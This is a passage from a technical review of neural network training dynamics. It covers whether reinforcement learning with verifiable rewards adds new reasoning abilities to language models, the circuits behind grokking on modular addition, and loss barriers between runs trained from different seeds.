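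The crossover can also occur at a much smaller k. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 20 passes through its problems. The base model overtook the trained model between k = 4 and k = 8 on the MATH-500 benchmark, and at about k = 16 on AIME 2025.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through one GRPO run on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 new ones:

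| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The drop in pass@256 was small at first and grew with training. It also depended on the algorithm, and models trained with three of the six algorithms compared slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems.

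On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model did not solve. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have generated them itself.

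Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes the model's existing solutions more frequent and doesn't create new ones. They also tested a Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by distillation, meaning that it had learned from the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This distilled model beat the base model at every k they tested. Better solutions therefore exist for a network of the same size and architecture, but reinforcement learning from the base model didn't reach them.

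### Lucky guesses

When k is large, a model can get credit for guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. This is less of a problem for programming results because random text almost never passes a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a filtered set of AIME problems, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, but the AIME check covers very few problems.

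Chains of thought are also hard to judge. One of the base model's AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gives 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The model found the right equation, but its answer, 73, is correct only because the two mistakes cancel.

### Training that starts from zero successes

The best evidence for new abilities comes from puzzles that the base model never solved in testing. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) introduces DELTA, a benchmark that includes puzzles based on the computer game *Manufactoria*. The model has to use a programming language that the researchers invented to write a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the HAS family, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

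Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training it with ordinary GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial rewards, equal to the share of tests that a program passed. This reward soon stopped rising, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test, but that was enough for training to continue with a strict reward, given only to programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped. The final model solved nearly every test puzzle.

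Partial rewards, like the intermediate labels for parity, let training build on incomplete solutions, but they aren't always enough. On a harder family called PREPEND, the partial score rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Afterwards it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two separately trained skills, up from almost none. It still failed nearly all problems with a different kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing.

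Longer training may also help. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL (2025), in which prolonged reinforcement learning improved results on tasks the base model did badly on, including two-dimensional letter puzzles. They note that such evidence often comes from large, mixed sets of problems, which makes it hard to tell what caused the gain. ProRL's result seems to conflict with the table above, where more training lowered pass@256, but the two studies used different problems and methods. Neither shows what happens in the much larger training runs at leading AI companies.

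*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success falls exponentially with its length. If each of 20 steps is right 70% of the time, the whole solution is right 0.08% of the time. Practice on shorter problems might raise each step to 90%, which would raise the whole solution's success rate to 12%. Training would have strengthened only steps the model already had, but the model could now solve a problem that was practically out of reach before.

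Another approach is to show the model a few solutions. Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's written solutions to 20 of these problems, continued with GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not sampled, this result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation but doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds such solutions by itself.

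### How probable a solution has to be

Whether an ability counts as new depends partly on k, the number of samples per problem. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough samples a base model could produce every solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@256 is 2.5%, but its pass@100,000 is nearly 100%. Raising its success rate to 90% would look like discovery at k = 256 but like sharpening at k = 100,000. Zero successes in DELTA's 12,800 attempts don't prove that the true rate was zero, because a model with a rate of one in 10,000 would have a 28% chance of failing every attempt.

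Theorists avoid the cut-off by working with the probability itself. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient as the largest value, over all problems and answers, of

(probability of the answer under the best model) / (probability of the answer under the base model)

The best model here is the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If this model gives a particular answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million times, the coefficient is at least 500,000.

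Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling needs a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of this coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the highest possible reward. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from models with other weights. Their proof uses a simplified model in which only the last layer changes.

The bound applies to computation, but the number of answers that need checking can be much smaller. An algorithm that deliberately looks for informative answers can succeed with few checks even when coverage is poor. Methods that only sample from the current model and reinforce the answers that succeed may need many checks as well as a lot of computation.

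Exploring step by step can also help. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time while the best model always does. The best model is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the base model to produce the whole solution, but only twice as likely to get each step right. Foster and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores one step at a time depends on the smaller ratio.

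Coverage comes from the base model's earlier training on text. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure coverage by how often an answer drawn from the training data's distribution is at least N times less probable under the model than under that distribution. They prove that this frequency determines whether picking the best of about N samples works well, and that learning to predict text tends to improve coverage, sometimes faster than it improves the average prediction.

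However, a lower loss doesn't guarantee better coverage. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the model's coverage sometimes got worse even as its predictions kept improving on average. The model with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that coverage's link to algorithms such as GRPO is less well understood than its link to picking the best sample.

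### Gains hidden by losses

A drop in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new, because it may have learned to solve some problems and lost the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary training causes such losses by continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but still concentrates the model's answers on fewer methods.

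Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 37% of the time.

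Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on groups with no correct answers, from which GRPO would get no gradient, and gave each wrong answer a fixed reward of −1. This makes the sampled mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including correct answers. After this training, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. The missing gradient therefore comes from how GRPO compares answers, and other scoring rules can avoid it.

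Their complete method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it stayed within half a point of the base model. These results are better evidence that training can avoid losing solutions than that it finds many new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that most of its method's advantage came from problems the model would have lost the ability to solve under ordinary training.

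Studies of the models' internal workings don't settle the dispute either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clear by the end, and presents them as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since they measured different things. Even if a feature is new, the base model may have been able to solve the same problems in another way.

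### Problems that barely improve despite correct answers

Sampling a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model learns much from it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examined hard problems, which the model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For 23.5% of these problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B went through at least one of three training runs without producing a correct answer. It did produce correct answers to another 30.2%, but still solved them less than 10% of the time at the end of training. Replaying earlier correct answers so that every group of eight answers contained one didn't close the gap, and neither did sampling 64 answers per problem.

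They suspect that the model represents these problems badly. Gradients from correct answers to these problems were unlike those from other problems, so progress elsewhere didn't carry over. The correct answers also often contained faulty reasoning, so training may have been reinforcing lucky guesses.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with five seeds and found that "unlearnable" is too strong. The success rate on these problems rose about a third as fast as on the other hard problems. Part of the difference in gradients came from having fewer correct answers to average over. With equal numbers of correct answers, easy problems' gradients were about 1.5 times as similar as those of the supposedly unlearnable ones, down from 2.3 times. So this small model, at least, does learn some problems slowly, for a reason that nobody has yet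 established.

### The model's own answers as training data

As in self-play, the model generates its own training data, so each update changes what it learns from next. An early preference can therefore strengthen itself.

Suppose a model uses method A for 10% of its answers and method B for 1%. Both methods always work, and the other 89% of its answers are wrong. A and B have the same advantage, but A gets ten times as much reinforcement because the model samples it ten times as often. In the simplest version, with one adjustable score for each of the three options, A makes up more than 98% of answers and B only 0.4% by the time wrong answers have fallen to about 1%. If earlier training had swapped the starting shares of A and B, their final shares would have been swapped too.

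Method B is now less than half as likely as before, although it never failed. If another problem can be solved only by B, the model is now less likely to solve it. This is one way training can stop a model from solving problems that the base model occasionally solved.

How the base model was trained matters for the same reason. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the data mixture in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then tended to amplify whichever patterns of behaviour that mixture had produced.

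Runs that start from the same model tend to get similar scores. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds. The standard deviation of pass@1 was about half a point or less for models with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical runs of a model with 8 billion weights. Their average scores differed by about 1.6 points on tasks like those in training and 2 points on other tasks.

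Runs with similar averages could still solve different problems. Chakma and colleagues checked this by listing the problems that were hard for each of their trained models. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of problems on both divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.75 for models trained from different seeds and 0.80 for a single model tested twice, so most of the apparent difference between seeds was sampling noise. These measurements don't show whether the runs solve problems by the same methods.

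Changing the earlier stages of training can affect the result much more than changing the seed. In another DELTA experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model first on basic *Manufactoria* puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the same HAS puzzles. The model learned to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles when the intermediate family was REGEX, which, like HAS, involves recognising patterns in the tape. Its success rate stayed low when the intermediate family was COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers.

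## Modular addition: late changes of algorithm and different circuits for one task

A network can replace its solution with a very different one long after it has fitted all its training data. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 2 because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The modulus p is usually prime. There are only p² problems, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

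The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about size or order, so it must learn from the examples how the symbols are related.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights on modular addition and similar tasks. In their best-known run, they trained on half of all division problems modulo 97. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

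The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. On one task, combining permutations of five objects, removing each percentage point of data near that limit added 40–50% to the typical training time. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. On some tasks, the network never generalised in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its examples, even when it trained on 95% of the problems.

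Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied what happens inside a one-layer transformer as it learns addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems, using the whole training set at every step. The network had memorised its examples by about step 1,400, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 steps.

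### How the trained network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds numbers by adding angles. With a modulus of 7, the method works like this for 5 + 4:

1. The network places the seven numbers around a circle, 51.4° apart, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°.
2. It combines the two angles, A and B, using the formulas cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are −0.22 and 0.97, which are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The remainder comes out automatically, because 462.9° and 102.9° are the same direction.
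3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.62, and all the others score less than zero.

With 113 numbers, neighbours are 3.2° apart, so the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle k × a × 360°/113. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. When the network adds the scores from all the circles, only the correct answer has a high total.

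The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing all five from its outputs left it no better than chance, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%. Four networks trained from other seeds used the same method, but with three or four different frequencies each.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up

To see when this circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues took two measurements throughout training. One was the training loss after removing the five frequencies, which shows how well the network does without the circuit. The other was the loss when the network used only those frequencies, which shows how well the circuit works by itself. The measurements divide training into three phases:

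- **Memorisation, up to step 1,400.** The network fits the training examples without using the circuit.
- **Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400.** The training and test losses stay flat. But removing the five frequencies now does more and more damage, and the frequencies alone give better and better answers. The network is moving from memorised answers to the circuit on examples it already gets right.
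- **Clean-up, steps 9,400 to 14,000.** The remains of the memorised solution disappear, and the test loss suddenly drops.

So the circuit forms gradually while the loss is flat, before test accuracy jumps, as with sparse parity. The other four seeds went through the same phases and also finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

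Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to be the main driver of the change. In Nanda and colleagues' setup, it shrank weights by 0.1% per step, so a weight with no gradient would halve in about 700 steps. Once the network fits its training data, the gradients are small and decay has more influence. A part of the network then persists only if shrinking it would raise the loss enough to produce a gradient that opposes the decay.

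*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit and a general circuit compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. For example, the memorising circuit might need 2 units of squared weights for each answer it stores, and the general circuit 1,000 units however many problems it solves. Memorising 3,800 training examples would then need 7,600 units, so the general circuit would be much more efficient. With 300 examples, memorising would need only 600 units and would be more efficient than the general circuit.

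This explanation predicts that a network can also lose its general solution if training continues on a much smaller set of examples, because weight decay should then favour memorisation again. It predicts too that the network may generalise only partly when the two solutions need weights of about the same size. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions and named the effects ungrokking and semi-grokking.

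Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues' network grokked in a million-step run without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking. One proposal is that instabilities in the optimiser can have a similar effect.

The delay also depends on the size of the initial weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports that large weights typically give a low training loss but a high test loss, and that only weights of intermediate size make both low. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples quickly but generalises only after the weights have shrunk. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks, so a late change of algorithm is not an inevitable stage of learning.

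### How well the halfway state predicts the end

Early circuits do not always survive training. At step 1,400, Nanda and colleagues' network had a memorised solution that was almost gone by step 14,000. At step 7,000, the network still performed on new problems as if it had only memorised its training data, although much of the final circuit was already in place.

The training loss may not reveal a late change either. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) tested this on addition modulo 23, with criteria fixed in advance. In one group, test accuracy passed 50% in all 20 runs without a meaningful fall in the training loss. In the other group, the accuracy threshold was 90%, and only 10 of 20 runs met the criterion, short of the 18 required.

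Looking inside the network is more informative, but it helps to know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies used by the finished network, then looked for them earlier in training. They also suggest checking all 56 possible frequencies, which can be done without the finished network, but only if researchers already know that the solution uses frequencies. For a new task, they may not know in advance what kind of structure to look for.

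Some features of the final circuit depend on the training method rather than on what formed early. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly the circuit was spread over the 256 neurons of the first hidden layer. Nearly all the neurons contributed equally when the network first fitted its training data. By the time the network generalised, the circuit was as concentrated as if it used only about 60% of them.

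The circuit shrinks because some neurons receive gradients too small to counteract weight decay. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, the effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254, while the algorithm stayed the same. Making this change after the network had grokked also spread the existing circuit across more neurons, without lowering test accuracy. The circuit's spread therefore depended more on the latest training method than on the network's history.

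### Clock and Pizza

Different architectures can also lead to different circuits. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. In a standard transformer, attention can multiply a number that depends on one input by a number that depends on the other, as the formulas for adding angles require. The paper calls this method the Clock. When attention was fixed so that it could only add the two inputs' vectors, the network used another method, the Pizza.

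The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. With a modulus of 7, the sums 5 + 4, 3 + 6 and 0 + 2 all equal 2, and the midpoints of their inputs all lie on the same line through the centre. The network only has to recognise the line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from two ReLUs, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

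The method works badly when the midpoint is close to the centre. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint for 5 + 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but the midpoint for 3 + 6 is only 0.22 away. If D is the angle between the two inputs and E is the angle between the correct answer and a candidate, the scores are:

Clock score = cos E

Pizza score = |cos(D/2)| × cos E

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle handles some input pairs that the others handle badly. A Clock network with three circles got every answer right.

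They then varied how much of the normal attention the network used. Networks with little attention used the Pizza method and those with more used the Clock, with a sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of attention. The architecture therefore largely predicted which method a network used.

But the comparison covers only a minority of networks. Among one-layer networks with perfect test accuracy, 34% arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to pass Zhong and colleagues' strict threshold. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed study of these to future work.

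### Are they the same algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers from 0 to 90 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

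A prime modulus has no factors to use in this way, but each circle can still narrow down the answer. With a modulus of 113, the numbers closest to the correct answer c on the frequency-14 circle are c ± 8 and c ± 16. On the frequency-35 circle, they are c ± 42 and c ± 29. Only c is close on both circles. Real neurons respond to a wider part of the circle, so the network needs more than two circles.

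McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, four circles with random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. Six are enough for a modulus ten times as large.

They tested transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Neurons in the first layer nearly always responded to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, as the theory assumes. But networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols) used all the available frequencies, about half the modulus. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

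In a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the models Zhong and colleagues had published. They plotted the inputs to the ReLU neurons for every pair of numbers. The Clock method should produce a circle, because it has already added the angles by this stage, while the Pizza method should fill a disc with midpoints. Both models produced a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally. They did find a torus in a network that received the two input vectors side by side instead of added together.

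The first steps of the two models therefore seem more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. But a shared first step doesn't explain why the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the Pizza model and much less in the Clock model.

Whether two networks have the same circuit thus depends on how closely we compare them. At the most general level, most of the networks researchers have analysed combine several circles to single out an answer. But the scores can follow different patterns in different architectures, and the frequencies differ even between seeds.

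The right level of detail for comparing networks depends on the purpose of the comparison. The general method is enough to explain why the networks get new problems right, but not to predict how they respond to internal changes. Removing frequency 14 seriously damages Nanda and colleagues' main network, but it should hardly affect another of their networks, which uses frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31. A very abstract description can also make any two correct solutions look alike, so it is useful only if it rules something out. McCracken and colleagues' description rules out lookup tables and predicts roughly how many circles deeper networks use.

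These networks also show that training doesn't necessarily find the solution with the fewest parts. A single circle is enough in principle, but with a modulus of 113 the correct answer would score only 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. A network would need very large weights to turn this into a confident answer, and weight decay penalises large weights. McCracken and colleagues rarely found single-circle solutions.

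Circles also occur in larger models trained on ordinary text. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes one circuit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that handles both ordinary sums and questions such as which month is six months after August.

### A model whose limits can be calculated exactly

Most networks are flexible enough to memorise any small set of examples, so it is hard to say exactly what they can't represent. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, designed a network for which they could calculate this. Its inputs x and y are complex numbers that represent a and b as points on a circle, so multiplying x by y adds their angles. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of x and y and raises it to a fixed power k.

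For k = 2, a unit with weights u and v computes

(ux + vy)² = u²x² + 2uvxy + v²y²

The three terms correspond to 2a, a + b and 2b. Adding more units only changes how much of each term the output contains. A network with k = 2 can therefore learn a + b, but one with k = 3 can't, because its terms correspond to 3a, 2a + b, a + 2b and 3b. In general, the network can represent ma + nb, for small non-negative whole numbers m and n, only if m + n = k. Kam and colleagues prove that for any other task, even the training loss stays above a fixed limit, however wide the network.

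The experiment covered 39 tasks modulo 97, with k from 2 to 6 and three seeds for each combination, or 585 runs in total. The theory correctly predicted whether training would succeed in 584 of them. All 510 runs on tasks the network couldn't represent failed, and 74 of the 75 runs on tasks it could represent succeeded. The remaining run, one seed of a + 5b with k = 6, failed at first but succeeded after longer training with a limit on the size of the gradients.

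The overall agreement of 99.8% overstates the evidence about gradient descent, because the 510 failures were mathematically certain. Only the other 75 runs test whether training finds a solution when one exists. It did in 74 of them, and the remaining run needed more training.

The task is also much easier than parity. For 40-bit parity, the network has to find one of about a trillion subsets, whereas here it only has to adjust the strengths of three to seven terms. Training and test accuracy rose together in these runs, so there was no grokking. With so few terms and about 3,760 training examples, the network can't fit them without also learning the general rule.

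A second experiment was harder because the networks had to learn which complex number should represent each symbol. In theory, they could then represent every task except multiplying a by b, and training solved the other 38 tasks for every k and every seed. Solving 90% of the representable cases took about 3,800 steps for k = 2 and 7,900 for k = 6.

For comparison, Kam and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network on the same tasks. It memorised the training examples for every task, but on the four hardest it generalised only after a delay of 3,700 to 7,500 steps.

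They also restricted a ReLU network by passing its input through a narrow layer. With one or two units in that layer, the network couldn't fit the training data for modular addition. With four or eight, it memorised the data but hadn't generalised after 50,000 steps. With 16, it generalised about 15,000 steps after memorising, and with 128, about 5,000 steps after. Kam and colleagues' proof doesn't cover ReLU networks, so the network may have failed to generalise with four or eight units either because no general solution is possible with so narrow a layer or because training didn't find one.

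## The same training repeated with different seeds

Networks trained on modular addition from different seeds mostly learned the same method but used different frequencies. Researchers could see this because they understood the circuit. They can't read the method from the weights of most networks, so they compare runs more crudely, by looking at how two networks' weights are related or how the networks behave on chosen inputs.

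These comparisons can give conflicting results. Two runs can behave almost identically even though their weights seem unrelated, or get nearly equal test scores but treat an unusual input in opposite ways.

### Loss barriers

Two networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights in the same places, so we can mix them weight by weight. A mixture of 30% and 70% takes 0.3 times each weight of the first network plus 0.7 times the matching weight of the second. All such mixtures lie on a straight line between the two networks in the loss landscape, and the loss barrier measures how far the loss rises along that line:

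barrier = largest value, for α from 0 to 1, of L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, L is the loss and α is the share of the first network. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are *linearly mode connected*, and researchers usually say they lie in the same basin.

In the two-weight network from the first section, the weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give zero loss. The midpoint (2, 2) outputs 8 instead of 6 on the training example and has a loss of 2. The straight path between the two networks therefore crosses a loss barrier of 2, even though they compute the same function. A curved path can avoid the barrier by staying on positive pairs with a product of 3, which all have zero loss. Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. found similar curved paths between image classifiers trained from different starting weights.

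A barrier of zero doesn't prove that two networks compute the same function either. In the first section's network with two inputs, the weights (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 0) both fit the training example because they add up to 3. Every mixture of them also adds up to 3 and fits the example, so there is no barrier. But the two networks give different outputs for the input (2, 0).

### When a run settles into a basin

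Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find out how early training determines the final basin. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and image alterations. They measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, and called the network stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line between the two trained copies.

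When they split the run at the very start, only the smallest network, a LeNet that reads handwritten digits, was stable. For all the others, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, although both copies had started from identical weights. Yet copies of the same network finished with almost equal accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ResNet-20's accuracy averaged 91.7% and varied by only about 0.1 points.

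Splitting the run later removed the barrier:

| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28th pass through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18th pass through the data | 20% |

These figures are for test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any splitting point tested.

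Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every copy a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were the same, so the pattern was due to the state of the network at the split.

### The butterfly effect

Frankle and colleagues trained their copies on different data at every step after the split. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a disturbance is enough to make the copies diverge. They gave both copies the same data in the same order, with the same image alterations and fully repeatable arithmetic, so that undisturbed copies ended up identical. Then they changed the weights of one copy once, at a chosen moment, and continued training both.

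The main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their size was enough to produce a large barrier at the end, and so was a similarly tiny change to a single weight. That is less variation than hardware ordinarily introduces, so even two runs with the same seed can end in different basins unless the hardware repeats its calculations exactly.

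When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, still produced a barrier. The direction of the change mattered later in training but hardly mattered at the start.

A saddle point shows how a tiny change can have such a large effect. In the linear network w₂w₁x, training from (0.001, 0.001) leads to the minimum at (1, 1), while training from (−0.001, −0.001), on the other side of the saddle point, leads to the one at (−1, −1). The barrier between these minima is ½. Weights move away from such a saddle point exponentially at first, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between their copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, so a single saddle point can't be the whole explanation.

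Training was more stable when the learning rate rose more slowly at the beginning and when the network was wider with fewer layers, but even both together did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start of training. The paper's main text reports that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, but its appendix reports the opposite.

### Reordering the hidden units

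Some barriers exist only because equivalent networks can have the same hidden units in a different order. Suppose network A has two hidden units. Unit 1 computes max(0, x), unit 2 computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, which is |x|. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, so the incoming weights are 1 and −1 in A, and −1 and 1 in B. Halfway between A and B, both incoming weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. If we swap B's units back, the two networks are identical and the barrier disappears.

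This is called permutation symmetry. The m hidden units in a layer can be arranged in m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 orders, and the function stays the same as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Three units have 6 orders, and 512 units have more than 10¹¹⁶⁶. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for a whole ResNet-50. Random starting weights don't favour any of these orders, so two seeds will almost never lead to the same one.

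Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the barriers between seeds come from differences in the order of the units, and that if a network is wide enough, we can reorder the units of most SGD solutions so that no barrier remains between them. Runs from different seeds would then end in the same basin, apart from the order of their units.

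They proved a version of this for networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, but only before training. After the best reordering, the difference between the mixed network's output and the mixture of the two outputs shrinks roughly like h^(−1/(2d + 4)). With ten inputs, halving that difference would take 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many hidden units. The theorem is therefore of little use for understanding the networks people train.

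Testing the conjecture directly would mean trying every order of a network's units, and even 16 units have about 2 × 10¹³ orders. Entezari and colleagues instead shuffled the units of one trained network at random to produce copies that certainly satisfy the conjecture. They then compared the barriers between these copies with the barriers between networks trained from different seeds. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar in size and responded similarly to changes in width and depth. A search for better orders also lowered both by similar amounts.

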